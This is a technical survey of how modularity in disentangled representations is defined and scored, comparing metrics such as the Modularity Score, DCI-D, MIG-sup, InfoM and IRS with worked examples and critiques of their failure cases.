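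For a grid with four columns, the code could store the horizontal position as a point on a circle, at 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. Moving the object one step to the right would turn this point by 90° and leave the parts for vertical position and colour unchanged. Four steps would bring both the object and the point back to where they started. In the paper's experiment, a variant of the β-VAE trained on images of such a grid learned a code that nearly met the definition, except that it lost the circular structure.

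The third condition is the interventional reading, with transformations in place of factors. It doesn't involve probabilities, so correlation can't affect whether a dimension passes. A dimension that copies the shape passes however often shape and size agree, while one that encodes their XOR fails because changing either factor changes its value.

The *Meta-analysis* points out that a constant code meets all three of the definition's conditions, because nothing changes it. One way to exclude such codes is to require that different transformations of the world have different effects on the code. The *Meta-analysis* also shows that the group definition and the product function use the same mathematical structure, which the group definition applies to transformations and the product function to factor values, splitting them into separate components.

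It also proves that if a code is modular and determines all the factors, each factor can be decoded from its own part of the code alone. The code made of shape and XOR shows why modularity is necessary. That code determines both factors, but recovering the size takes both dimensions. If the encoder adds noise, the parts of the code must also be independent of each other given the factors. Otherwise an encoder could flip a coin, store the result in one dimension and store its XOR with the shape in another. Each dimension alone would look like noise, but together they would reveal the shape.

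The symmetry definition can reject factors that seem reasonable, such as a solid object's rotations about three axes. The result of combining rotations about different axes depends on their order. If an arrow that points up is turned by 90° about an axis running left to right and then by 90° about one running front to back, it ends up pointing towards or away from the viewer. In the opposite order, it ends up pointing sideways. The group of 3D rotations therefore doesn't split into one subgroup per axis, so the definition treats orientation as a single factor, which can still be separate from colour. Under the functional reading, if someone lists three angles as factors, a code with one angle in each dimension counts as modular.

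### Who chooses the factors?

Even when the group splits, it may split in more than one way. "Change the shape" and "change the size" generate every transformation of the two-bit images, but so do "change the shape" and "change both". With the second pair, a code made of the XOR and a copy of the size is disentangled, because changing the shape affects only the XOR and changing both affects only the copy of the size. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* acknowledges that some possible splits mix properties such as position and colour, but calls them unnatural. It assumes that someone has already supplied a useful split, and suggests that an agent could find the natural one by acting on the world and seeing what stays the same. The title of *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes the stronger claim that interaction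 is necessary.

The same data may also have several natural lists of factors. On the grid, position can count as one factor or two. A code that stores the sum and the difference of the coordinates is entangled if position counts as two factors, but disentangled if it counts as one, because both dimensions then belong to position and neither responds to colour. The authors regard this as useful because different tasks call for different levels of detail.

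Fruit is a harder case because type and colour are correlated. Nearly all strawberries are red, so Almudévar and colleagues ask what it would mean to separate a strawberry from the colour red. They point out that representing type and colour separately would let a model generate a red banana, or avoid mistaking a yellow strawberry for a lemon. But someone who only wants to sort ordinary fruit could treat "red strawberry" as a single value of one factor and lose very little.

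Whether a code dimension counts as modular also depends on which factors are listed. Almudévar and colleagues call variations that are irrelevant to the task, such as the fruit's shadow, nuisances. A dimension that mixes fruit type with shadow still counts as modular if shadow isn't on the list. They therefore prefer a stricter property, minimality, under which a dimension may carry no information about the image beyond one listed factor. But they note that testing for unknown nuisances is difficult and perhaps impossible.

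The choice becomes unavoidable when some factors determine others. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe a circuit in which sensors record temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Two physical laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α describes the material. All four quantities can be measured separately, but only two can vary freely. This differs from ordinary correlation. If a thermostat made temperature and current tend to rise together, each could still vary somewhat without the other. Once current and resistance are fixed, the voltage has no freedom left.

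Suppose a code dimension tracks the voltage. If the list of factors includes all four quantities, the dimension is a function of one factor and satisfies the functional reading. If the list contains only temperature and current, which describe the circuit just as completely, the same dimension depends on both factors and does not satisfy it. For example, suppose a resistor has a resistance of 100 ohms at 20 °C, with α = 0.004 per degree. A current of 0.1 amperes gives 10 volts. Raising the current to 0.12 amperes gives 12 volts, and so does heating the resistor to 70 °C at the original current.

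The interventional reading doesn't settle the matter because its test can't be carried out with all four quantities on the list. Nobody can change the current while holding both resistance and voltage fixed. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation alone.

If researchers may add factors after seeing a code, they can make any dimension count as modular under the functional reading. The XOR of shape and size becomes modular once "whether shape and size match" is on the list of factors, just as the voltage dimension does once voltage is. A claim that a code is modular therefore means little unless researchers chose the list before seeing the code, for reasons unrelated to it.

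## How is modularity scored?

Researchers can score a code by comparing each of its dimensions with each factor on a fixed list. Most scores start from a table with one row per dimension and one column per factor. A perfectly modular code has at most one non-zero entry in each row. The scores differ in how they fill the table and in how they turn a row with several non-zero entries into a number.

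### The table of mutual information

Ridgeway and Mozer fill the table with mutual information. Their factors have discrete values but their code dimensions are continuous, so they first sort the code values into bins:

1. Encode a sample of images whose factor values are known.
2. For each code dimension, divide the range of its values into 20 bins of equal width, and replace each value with the number of its bin.
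3. For each dimension and factor, find P(b, v), the proportion of images that fall in bin b and have factor value v.
4. Compute I = Σ P(b, v) log₂ [P(b, v) / (P(b) P(v))], summing over all bins and factor values.

For the entangled code in the running example, which stores the sum and the difference of the two positions, the table looks like this before binning, in bits:

| Code dimension | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Size | Shape |
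|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum of positions) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (difference of positions) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (size) | 0 | 0 | 2.58 | 0 |
| 4 (shape) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |

Knowing the sum still leaves about 4.28 of the 5 bits of uncertainty about either position, so the entries in the first row are small.

Binning loses some information. If a dimension copied the horizontal position exactly, its 32 values would share 20 bins. Twelve bins would hold two positions each, so the table would show 4.25 bits instead of 5. Using 20 bins is a convention. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses 20 bins and 10,000 samples for dSprites but 50 bins for another data set.

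### The Modularity Score

Ridgeway and Mozer compare each row of the table with a template, which is the row an ideally modular dimension would have. The template keeps the largest entry and replaces the rest with zeros. If mᵢf is the mutual information between dimension i and factor f, tᵢf is the template's entry, θᵢ is the largest entry in the row and N is the number of factors, the deviation from the template is

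δᵢ = Σf (mᵢf − tᵢf)² / (θᵢ² (N − 1)).

The dimension's score is 1 − δᵢ, and the Modularity Score of the code is the plain average over all dimensions.

In the table above, the first row differs from its template by a single entry of 0.72. The deviation is 0.72² / (0.72² × 3) = 1/3, so the first dimension scores 0.67. The second dimension also scores 0.67 and the other two score 1, so the code's score, the mean of the four, is 0.83.

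Each part of the formula has consequences:

- Dividing by θᵢ² means that only the relative sizes of the entries matter. A dimension with 0.01 bits about one factor and none about the others scores 1, just like a perfect copy.
- Squaring makes small leaks very cheap. With four factors, a second entry a tenth as large as the first lowers the dimension's score by only 0.003.
- Dividing by N − 1 puts zero at the point where a dimension is equally informative about every factor.
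- The plain average gives every dimension the same weight, even one that carries almost no information.

A dead dimension has a row of zeros, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Estimates from a finite sample are rarely exactly zero, so in practice the dimension's score depends mostly on sampling noise.

Ridgeway and Mozer report an explicitness score alongside the Modularity Score. For each value of each factor, they train a logistic regression on the whole code to separate images with that value from the rest. They average the areas under the classifiers' ROC curves. Each area is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the value above a random image without it.

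### DCI-D

Eastwood and Williams fill the table differently. They train one predictor per factor, which receives the whole code, and record how much it relies on each code dimension. They used two kinds of predictor:

- A lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights towards zero. After rescaling all variables to the same spread, they took the absolute value of each weight as the importance.
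- A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, here ten. A dimension's importance depends on how often the trees split the data on it.

Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j. Dividing each entry by its row total gives proportions Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The dimension's score is one minus the entropy of these proportions, with logarithms to base N so that the entropy lies between 0 and 1:

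Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_N Pᵢⱼ.

DCI-D is a weighted average of these scores. Each dimension's weight is its row total divided by the table's total, so a dead dimension, which the predictors hardly use, has almost no effect.

For the sum-and-difference code, a linear predictor of either position gives dimensions 1 and 2 weights of equal size, so the two dimensions are equally important for both positions. Each dimension's importance is split ½ and ½ between the positions. The entropy of this split to base 4 is ½, so each dimension scores 0.5. Dimensions 3 and 4 each score 1. All four dimensions count equally in the average, so DCI-D is 0.75.

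The predictor takes all the dimensions as input together, so an entry in this table can depend on the other dimensions. If two dimensions are identical copies of the size, a lasso may give a nonzero weight to only one of them, although both have the same mutual information with size.

The choice of predictor also matters. These are the DCI-D scores that Eastwood and Williams found for the codes of their teapot images:

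| Encoder | Lasso | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Every score is higher with the forest, and the β-VAE's score moves from just below the VAE's to just above it. Ridgeway and Mozer preferred their own formula partly because DCI-D requires choosing the strength of the lasso penalty and the depth of the trees. This is a fair objection, though their own score requires choosing bins.

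Lassos and forests have a built-in measure of each input's importance, but most neural networks don't. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *DCI-ES*, showed that DCI-D can still be computed for any predictor with a general method for estimating how much each input contributes to the predictor's accuracy. They also described a code that mixes all the factors linearly and equally in every dimension. A linear predictor recovers the factors perfectly from this code, yet its DCI-D is 0 because every dimension is equally important for every factor.

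### MIG-sup and InfoM

Two later scores use mutual information again but first divide each entry by the entropy of its factor. The result is the proportion of the uncertainty about the factor that the dimension removes. This puts factors with many values on the same scale as factors with few.

Li and colleagues (2020) proposed MIG-sup in *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations*. For each dimension, it subtracts the second-largest normalised entry from the largest, then averages these gaps over the "meaningful" dimensions. In the running example, the sum and the difference each have a gap of 0, and the other two dimensions each have a gap of 1, so MIG-sup is 0.5.

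The gap can't be larger than the largest entry, so a noisy dimension that removes 40% of the uncertainty about one factor and none about the others gets a MIG-sup of 0.4, although it is perfectly modular. MIG-sup therefore also measures how informative a dimension is about its main factor. Carbonneau and colleagues add that Li and colleagues don't explain how to decide which dimensions are meaningful, and that the score can change a lot with the threshold.

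Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, use a ratio instead. Their score, InfoM, takes the largest entry as a share of the row total. This share can't be smaller than 1/N, so they rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

InfoM for one dimension = (largest entry / row total − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

The sum of the two positions has a share of ½ and scores (½ − ¼) / (1 − ¼) = 1/3. The whole code scores 0.67. Hsu and colleagues chose the ratio because the gap in MIG-sup depends only on the two largest entries, so a dimension could carry a little information about many more factors without lowering its score.

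They remove inactive dimensions, then take a plain average. A continuous dimension counts as inactive if its range is less than a twentieth of the widest dimension's range. They avoid bins because they found that the estimates depended heavily on the choice of bins. For continuous codes, they instead use an estimator based on the distance from each sample to its third-nearest neighbour.

InfoM and DCI-D can give very different scores for the same code, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which metric produced it. Hsu and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images without the VAE's noise or penalty, on the 3D Shapes images. Its code scored 0.41 on InfoM and 0.11 on DCI-D.

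### One dimension, four scores

The formulas are easiest to compare on a single dimension. Suppose there are seven factors with equal entropies, and a dimension is equally informative about two of them and uninformative about the other five. Suppose also that it has equal importance in the predictors of those two factors.

- **Modularity Score:** One entry differs from the template, and it is as large as the maximum. The deviation is 1/6, so the score is 0.83.
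- **DCI-D:** The proportions are ½ and ½, with an entropy of log₇ 2 ≈ 0.36, so the score is 0.64.
- **InfoM:** The largest entry is half the row total, so the score is (1/2 − 1/7) / (1 − 1/7) ≈ 0.42.
- **MIG-sup:** The two largest entries are equal, so the score is 0.

Here is what happens as the dimension becomes equally informative about more of the seven factors:

| Factors the dimension informs about | Modularity Score | DCI-D | InfoM | MIG-sup |
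|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | up to 1 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Modularity Score, DCI-D and InfoM are lowest when a dimension is equally informative about every factor. The Modularity Score falls by 1/6 for each extra factor, while DCI-D and InfoM fall most when the second factor is added. MIG-sup is lowest whenever a dimension is most informative about two or more factors equally, so it is the same for an equal blend of two factors as for an equal blend of seven.

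If the dimension were only half as informative about the second factor as about the first, and the importances followed the same pattern, it would score 0.96 on the Modularity Score, 0.67 on DCI-D and 0.61 on InfoM. Its MIG-sup would be half its largest normalised entry.

This dimension is equally informative about two factors, yet its Modularity Score is 0.83, which sounds close to perfect. Someone who labelled it with one factor's name would be badly misled. DCI-D and InfoM seem better matched to the requirement of "at most one factor" because they penalise a second factor more heavily, and mixing in a second factor does most of the harm to interpretation.

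The number of factors on the list can also affect the score. The same two-factor blend gets a Modularity Score of 0 when those two factors are the only ones listed, 0.75 when there are five and 0.83 when there are seven. DCI-D rises from 0 to 0.57 and then 0.64, while MIG-sup stays at 0. Adding factors that a dimension doesn't encode therefore makes it look more modular under the Modularity Score and DCI-D, so it is risky to compare these scores across data sets with different numbers of factors.

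### Tests that hold a factor fixed

The oldest scores don't use such a table. They fix one factor, vary the others and look at which code dimensions stay still.

Higgins and colleagues proposed the first of these tests with the β-VAE. As Carbonneau and colleagues describe it, the procedure is:

1. Pick a factor at random and draw pairs of images that share its value but differ freely in everything else.
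2. Encode both images in each pair and take the absolute difference on every code dimension.
3. Average the differences over the pairs. This gives one training example, labelled with the factor that was fixed.
4. Repeat many times and train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from the averaged differences. Its accuracy is the score.

If the code is modular, the dimensions for the fixed factor show no difference, which makes the factor easy to name.

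Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE test draws sets of images, each with one factor fixed. For each set, it divides each code dimension by its usual spread and finds the dimension that varies least. It then assigns each dimension to the factor that was most often fixed when that dimension varied least. The score is the proportion of sets for which this assignment gives the right factor. Only the dimension that varies least counts, so it can carry a small amount of information about a second factor without lowering the score. Li and colleagues designed MIG-sup to penalize such small amounts more.

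The Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) measures how far a dimension moves instead of asking a classifier to name a factor. Suter and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, define it through interventions, which set a factor from outside while leaving the others alone. For one code dimension and one factor, the calculation on noise-free images is:

1. Fix the factor at one of its values and find the dimension's mean over all settings of the other factors.
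2. Find the setting of the other factors that takes the dimension furthest from this mean, and record the distance.
3. Do this for every value of the fixed factor and average the distances, weighting each by how common the value is.
4. Divide by the largest distance between the dimension's value for any image and its overall mean, and subtract the result from 1.

The dimension's score is its highest score for any factor. Suter and colleagues then average the scores across the whole code, weighting each dimension by the largest distance from step 4, so dimensions that hardly move contribute little.

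In the two-bit images from earlier, a dimension that copies the shape stays constant when the shape is fixed, so it scores 1. If a dimension adds shape and size, fixing the shape leaves two possible values, each ½ away from their mean. Across all images, the furthest value is 1 away from the overall mean, so the score is 1 − ½/1 = 0.5. For the XOR of the two bits, both distances are ½, so the score is 1 − ½/½ = 0.

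The XOR result shows an advantage of IRS over the mutual-information table, where this dimension has a row of zeros and looks unused. IRS also gives a perfect score to a dimension that copies the shape, however strongly shape and size are correlated. Of the scores here, IRS is the closest to the interventional reading of modularity.

Suter and colleagues estimate the score from a fixed data set, so a dimension that detects yellow bananas would still score 1 if the data contained no red bananas. They also assume that the factors don't cause one another, which rules out lists such as current, resistance and voltage. Because the score uses the largest movement rather than a typical one, a few unusual images can change it a lot.

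### Why MIG and SAP measure compactness

The Mutual Information Gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, is easy to mistake for a modularity score. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* calls it a "general detector for disentanglement". But MIG reads the table by columns. For each factor, it finds the two dimensions with the most information about that factor and computes

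MIG for one factor = (largest entry − second-largest entry) / entropy of the factor.

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures compactness. For each factor, it takes the gap in mutual information between the two dimensions most informative about that factor, then averages the gaps over factors. A large gap means that one dimension holds much more information about the factor than any other does. MIG doesn't fall when several factors share a dimension, so Li and colleagues introduced MIG-sup, which instead takes the gap between the two factors that each dimension is most informative about.

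The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score measures how well each single dimension predicts each factor, using a linear regression for continuous factors and a decision tree for categorical ones. For each factor, it then takes the difference between the prediction scores of the two best dimensions.

MIG and the Modularity Score can give opposite results for the same code. For example, a single dimension might number the four combinations of shape and size from 0 to 3, while all the other dimensions carry no information. MIG is then 1, because that dimension determines both factors. But if shape and size are the only factors, the Modularity Score is 0, because the dimension mixes them completely.

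In the second code, two dimensions both copy the size. The code is modular, but these two dimensions are equally informative about size, so the gap is 0. Carbonneau and colleagues tested this case with codes for four angles. When each angle was stored twice, MIG and SAP were both 0, while the Modularity Score, MIG-sup and DCI-D with a random forest were all 1. When each angle was stored as a sine and a cosine, MIG was still 0 and the Modularity Score was still 1, but MIG-sup fell to 0.7, presumably because neither the sine nor the cosine alone determines the angle.

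The same distinction applies to the other scores in these families. Eastwood and Williams calculate completeness from the columns of their importance table, and Hsu and colleagues calculate InfoC, a compactness score, from the columns of theirs. Neither a low nor a high MIG shows whether a code mixes factors.

### Scores in recent papers

Researchers still use the 2018 scores, sometimes with important changes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDLAM*, trained a model on videos of robots and people to represent what changes from one frame to the next. Its code has four groups of 32 dimensions. They scored it on 5,000 pairs of frames against seven recorded factors, six for the movement of the robot's hand and one for its gripper. They report these results:

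| Code | Modularity Score | MIG | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDLAM | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Best of five earlier models | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Yang and colleagues call the scores "label-free" because the model trained without factor labels, but computing them still requires the recorded factors. They used 20 bins with equal numbers of samples, while Ridgeway and Mozer used bins of equal width.

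The biggest change is that this Modularity Score applies to groups of dimensions. Yang and colleagues pooled the mutual information within each group before applying the formula, and treated the whole code of each earlier model as one group. With seven factors and four groups, at least one group must carry more than one factor for the code to represent them all. The score would be 0.875 for any division of the factors in which each factor belongs to exactly one group, each group has at least one factor, and each group is equally informative about all of its factors. GDLAM's 0.86 is close to this, so it is a good result for four groups, but it doesn't show that single dimensions are modular.

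The comparison with the earlier models is less convincing. A single group has to contain all of the code's information about all seven factors, which lowers its score even if its individual dimensions are perfectly modular. Some of the gap between 0.58 and 0.86 probably comes from how the codes were divided for scoring.

Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, had no record of the generative factors of their microscope images, so they trained encoders on synthetic drawings with known factors and then continued training on the real images. To check whether the code had stayed disentangled, they measured DCI-D for modularity and MIG for compactness on the synthetic drawings. Further training lowered DCI-D from 0.44 to between 0.33 and 0.41, depending on the microscopy data set, and MIG from 0.40 to between 0.31 and 0.38. This is a sensible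 workaround, but it doesn't measure whether the code is modular on real images of cells or plankton.

Two modularity scores can rank the same codes differently. In *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026) built speech encoders that first split the sound into frequency components. On simulated vowels, their codes scored higher than those of VAEs on both DCI-D and the Modularity Score. On real recordings, where the factors were the speech sound and the speaker, their codes scored higher on DCI-D but lower on the Modularity Score.

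## When do modularity scores mislead?

When two scores conflict for a trained encoder, the conflict doesn't show which one is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how the code relates to the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 settings on each of two image sets and found that which setting looked best depended on the score. Some pairs of scores tended to rank the models in opposite orders.

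For their main tests, they therefore wrote the codes as formulas instead of training encoders. A code that copies each factor into its own dimension is modular by construction, so a modularity score well below 1 for that code is wrong.

### Noise, weak dimensions and missing factors

The first test started with eight independent factors, each copied into its own code dimension, and gradually replaced the copies with noise:

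z = (1 − α)v + αn,

where v is the list of factor values, n is random noise and α runs from 0 to 1. As α rises, the factors get harder to recover, but each dimension still informs about only one of them. At α = 1 only noise is left. A good modularity score should therefore stay high for most of the way and be close to 0 at the end.

DCI-D was robust to moderate noise, but with a lasso as the predictor, it was still above 0.3 when the code was pure noise. The lasso's penalty sets some weights to zero and leaves others slightly above zero by chance, which looks like specialisation. The Modularity Score was also too high for pure noise, and Carbonneau and colleagues found that it overestimated modularity in most of their experiments.

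The Modularity Score has this problem because it divides by the largest entry in each row. Suppose a code dimension has 0.010 bits of mutual information with one factor, 0.004 with a second and 0.002 with a third. Nobody could use this dimension to read any of the factors. Its score is

1 − (0.004² + 0.002²) / (0.010² × 2) = 0.90,

exactly as it would be with 1, 0.4 and 0.2 bits. In a code of ten dimensions, suppose one mixes all three factors equally and the other nine are as weak as this one. The only useful dimension scores 0, but the plain average gives the code 0.81. DCI-D would be close to 0, because it weights each dimension by its importance.

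The same flaw can make a good code look bad. Carbonneau and colleagues took the noise-free code for eight factors and scored it against shorter and shorter lists of factors, as happens when researchers haven't recorded everything that varies in their data. The score should have stayed the same because the code didn't change. DCI-D passed this test, but the Modularity Score, MIG-sup and IRS failed. MIG-sup failed partly because Carbonneau and colleagues averaged it over all dimensions instead of choosing a threshold to select the "meaningful" ones.

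Suppose each of a code's eight dimensions copies a different one of eight factors, but only four of the factors are listed. The four dimensions that copy listed factors each get a Modularity Score of 1. The other four have no real information about the listed factors, but with 20,000 samples and ten bins for each variable, sampling error alone produces mutual information estimates of about 0.003 bits. These estimates differ slightly by chance, which gives each of the four dimensions a score of about a third. By this rough calculation, a perfect code scores about 0.67.

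IRS comes closest to the interventional reading of modularity, but it doesn't reach 1 even for a perfect code of continuous factors, because two images in the same bin still have slightly different factor values. It also falls steadily as noise increases, so a low IRS may be due to noise in the code rather than mixing of factors.

### Mixed and repeated factors

In another test, each dimension blended two neighbouring factors:

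zⱼ = (1 − α)vⱼ + αvⱼ₋₁,

with the last factor wrapping round to the first dimension. At α = 0.5 every dimension is an equal blend of two factors, so none of them is modular. The classifier test that Higgins and colleagues introduced with the β-VAE still gave this code a perfect score. When one factor is fixed, the two dimensions that contain it vary less than the others, and each factor has a different pair. The classifier can therefore always name the factor, although no dimension belongs to it alone.

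This code has a Modularity Score of about 0.86 and a MIG-sup of 0 by the formulas given earlier. Carbonneau and colleagues judged DCI-D best at distinguishing this code from one in which every dimension mixes all eight factors.

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, found similar failures by looking for counterexamples. They required a score to be high for every code that has the property it is meant to measure, and low for every code that lacks it. Their counterexample to the FactorVAE test has three independent factors and three dimensions:

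- z₁ = 0.5v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.5v₃
- z₂ = 0.4v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 0.5v₃
- z₃ = 0.4v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.6v₃

The first dimension, z₁, depends on the third factor as much as on the first, yet the test gives this code a perfect score of 1. The test checks only which dimension varies least when a factor is fixed. That dimension is always z₁ for the first factor, z₂ for the second and z₃ for the third, so the test finds a consistent match.

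Storing a factor in several dimensions should leave a modularity score unchanged. In the test with four angles described earlier, every modularity score was at least 0.9 when the code held plain copies of the angles. When it held their sines and cosines instead, MIG-sup fell to 0.7, and IRS and DCI-D with a lasso fell to 0.8. The lasso result was apparently lower because a linear predictor can't combine a sine and a cosine into an angle. The lasso also overstated compactness. When a code held four copies of each factor, the lasso used only one, so the completeness score was a perfect 1, compared with 0.4 for a random forest.

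Carbonneau and colleagues base most of their case for DCI with random forests on these results, and they call it the best all-round choice. It gives separate scores for the three properties and needs no bins. It can also capture nonlinear relationships, and its weights keep dead dimensions from affecting the result. In their summary table, they don't credit the Modularity Score with measuring modularity.

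Random-forest DCI, the recommended method, was by far the slowest of those tested, and the forest needs tuning. A forest that overfits will rely on irrelevant dimensions and make the code look less modular than it is. Even with 10,000 samples, the likely error in the score was estimated at about 0.03, so smaller differences between two encoders mean little.

### Where DCI-D goes wrong

Sepliarskaia and colleagues also built two codes to show that DCI-D fails, but these examples are less damaging than the ones above. In the first, which has eleven factors and eleven dimensions, each dimension has 80% of its importance for one factor and 2% for each of the other ten. They consider this code disentangled, yet its DCI-D is only 0.6. If the remaining 20% all went to a single second factor, DCI-D would be 0.79, so the score is lower when the same 20% is spread over more factors. That seems wrong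 for someone who wants to name the dimension, since a strong second factor is more likely to mislead them than ten faint ones. But a score well below 1 is still reasonable, because a fifth of each dimension's importance is for factors other than its main one.

In the second example, one dimension is important only for the first factor. The other dimension has a tenth as much total importance, 90% of it for the second factor and 10% for the first. DCI-D is 0.957, although the code has almost lost the second factor. Sepliarskaia and colleagues count this high score as a failure of DCI-D. It is a failure if DCI-D is meant to measure everything people want from a code, but the code is close to modular. An explicitness score would reveal the missing factor.

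Joshi and colleagues tested DCI-D more systematically in February 2026, again with codes built from formulas. They asked whether scores can show that an encoder has recovered the true factors. Recovering the factors requires more than modularity, because a modular code may leave some out.

They compared DCI-D with two other measures. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different code dimension so that the total correlation is as high as possible, then averages the correlations. R² is the proportion of variation in the factors that a predictor can explain from the whole code. In their survey of 62 papers on recovering hidden factors, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI.

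#### Correlated factors

MCC can be close to 1 for a mixed code if the factors are correlated. Suppose that one dimension is the first factor plus half of the second, and another is the second factor plus half of the first. From a formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, the correlation between each dimension and its main factor is

(1 + ρ/2) / √(1.25 + ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two factors. With independent factors this is 0.89. When ρ is 0.9 it is 0.99, although the encoder is the same and mixes the factors just as much.

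DCI-D, by contrast, was close to 0 for mixed codes. Joshi and colleagues call this a false negative because it happened even when they set the degree of mixing low. But they measured mixing by the condition number of the mixing matrix, the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch. A pure rotation has the lowest possible condition number because it stretches every direction equally, yet it can mix all the factors thoroughly. Their matrices included random rotations, so codes with a low condition number were probably heavily mixed too. If so, DCI-D was correct to be near 0 as a measure of modularity, even though a linear predictor could have recovered every factor.

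A clearer error appeared when one factor was a function of another, such as its cube. A code that copied every factor then scored below 1, because a tree-based predictor can predict the cube from either dimension and may assign importance to both. A linear predictor should avoid this, since each factor is proportional to its own dimension.

#### Dropped factors

Joshi and colleagues also removed dimensions from a perfect code, so that it no longer contained some of the factors. Their paper is inconsistent about what happened to DCI-D. According to the caption of the opening figure, disentanglement is perfect even when nine of ten factors are lost, and a proof in the appendix supports this. But in the main account of the experiment, DCI-D declines steadily as factors disappear.

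The proof assumes that no dimension is important for predicting a lost factor. That factor's column in the table is then all zeros, and each remaining dimension is still important for just one factor, so DCI-D stays at 1. The decline could come from how software computes importance. Some tree-based predictors rescale their importances to add up to 1 for every factor, including those they can't predict. If a code keeps five of ten factors, one per dimension, and the importance for each lost factor is spread evenly over the five dimensions, DCI-D falls to 0.35.

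This would explain both statements, but it is only a guess about the experiment. The proof's answer is the better one for modularity, because removing some dimensions doesn't make the others mix factors. A DCI-D of 1 misleads only readers who take it to mean that the code contains all the factors. MCC has the same limitation, since it stayed at 1 even when only one factor was left.

#### More dimensions than factors

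DCI-D can be high for a code that isn't modular if the code has many more dimensions than factors. Joshi and colleagues built codes in which every dimension was a linear mixture of the factors. DCI-D was about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor and about 0.80 with 10.

A likely reason is that a large set of random mixtures contains a few that happen to be dominated by one factor. The predictor for that factor can rely on those few, so the rest get little importance and therefore little weight in the average. The weights that keep dead dimensions from distorting DCI-D would then also hide the mixed ones. A randomly chosen dimension of this code would probably contain several factors, whatever the score. DCI-D is therefore unreliable for comparing a small code with a much larger one.

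DCI-D scored large modular codes more accurately than MCC. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over its own group of dimensions, DCI-D stayed near 1, while MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten. MCC fell because it pairs each factor with just one dimension, and no single dimension captured the whole factor.

#### Codes of pure noise

Finally, Joshi and colleagues scored random numbers that had nothing to do with the factors. With half as many dimensions as samples, and as many dimensions as factors, MCC was 0.83. In a small sample, some random dimension will correlate with almost any factor, and MCC picks the best matches. They estimate that the resulting score is at least about

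√(2 ln m / n),

where m is the number of dimensions and n is the number of samples.

They conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever the ratio of dimensions to samples (m/n) is above about 0.1. Their formula doesn't support this rule, because it depends much more on the number of samples than on the ratio. It predicts an MCC of 0.48 for 10 dimensions and 20 samples, but only 0.08 for 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, which is the same ratio. The formula is also imprecise for small samples, where it underestimated the scores they observed.

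DCI-D was close to 0 for noise when samples were plentiful and moderately too high when they were scarce. This seems to conflict with the result from Carbonneau and colleagues, who got more than 0.3 for noise using a lasso with 20,000 samples and only eight dimensions. The two groups probably used different predictors or penalties. Noise can score well above 0 even with a large sample, so the only safe check is to score noise with the same predictor and settings.

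### Proposed repairs

Sepliarskaia and colleagues proposed a score called 3CharM, which Carbonneau and colleagues call DCIMIG. For each code dimension, it calculates the gap in mutual information between the top two factors and assigns that gap to the top factor. Only the largest gap assigned to each factor counts. The score is the sum of these gaps divided by the total entropy of the factors. A dimension with little information about any factor therefore adds almost nothing to the score, and a factor that the code doesn't capture adds zero.

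3CharM can mislead because it combines several properties into one number. A score of 0.5 could mean that the dimensions mix factors, in which case the code lacks modularity. But a modular code could also score 0.5 if it copies half of the factors perfectly and omits the rest, or if every factor has its own dimension but noise has removed half of the information.

Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, tried to fix the weak-dimension problem while keeping separate scores. Their Exclusivity Disentanglement Index (EDI) first divides the information that a dimension has about a factor by the information that the whole code has about it. The modularity of the dimension is then

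largest share − √(mean of the squares of the other shares).

They assign this value to the dimension's main factor, add up the values for each factor, cap each total at 1, and average the totals over the factors.

Suppose the whole code has 1 bit about each of three factors. The weak dimension with 0.010, 0.004 and 0.002 bits then adds only about 0.007 to its factor's credit, instead of counting as 90% modular. The square root also penalizes mixing more. If there are seven factors and a dimension holds all the code's information about two of them, its value is 0.59, compared with 0.83 on the Modularity Score. Julka and colleagues avoid bins by training a small neural network to estimate each piece of mutual information, which replaces the choice of bins with choices about training. EDI still falls when a code omits factors, because a missing factor gets no credit.

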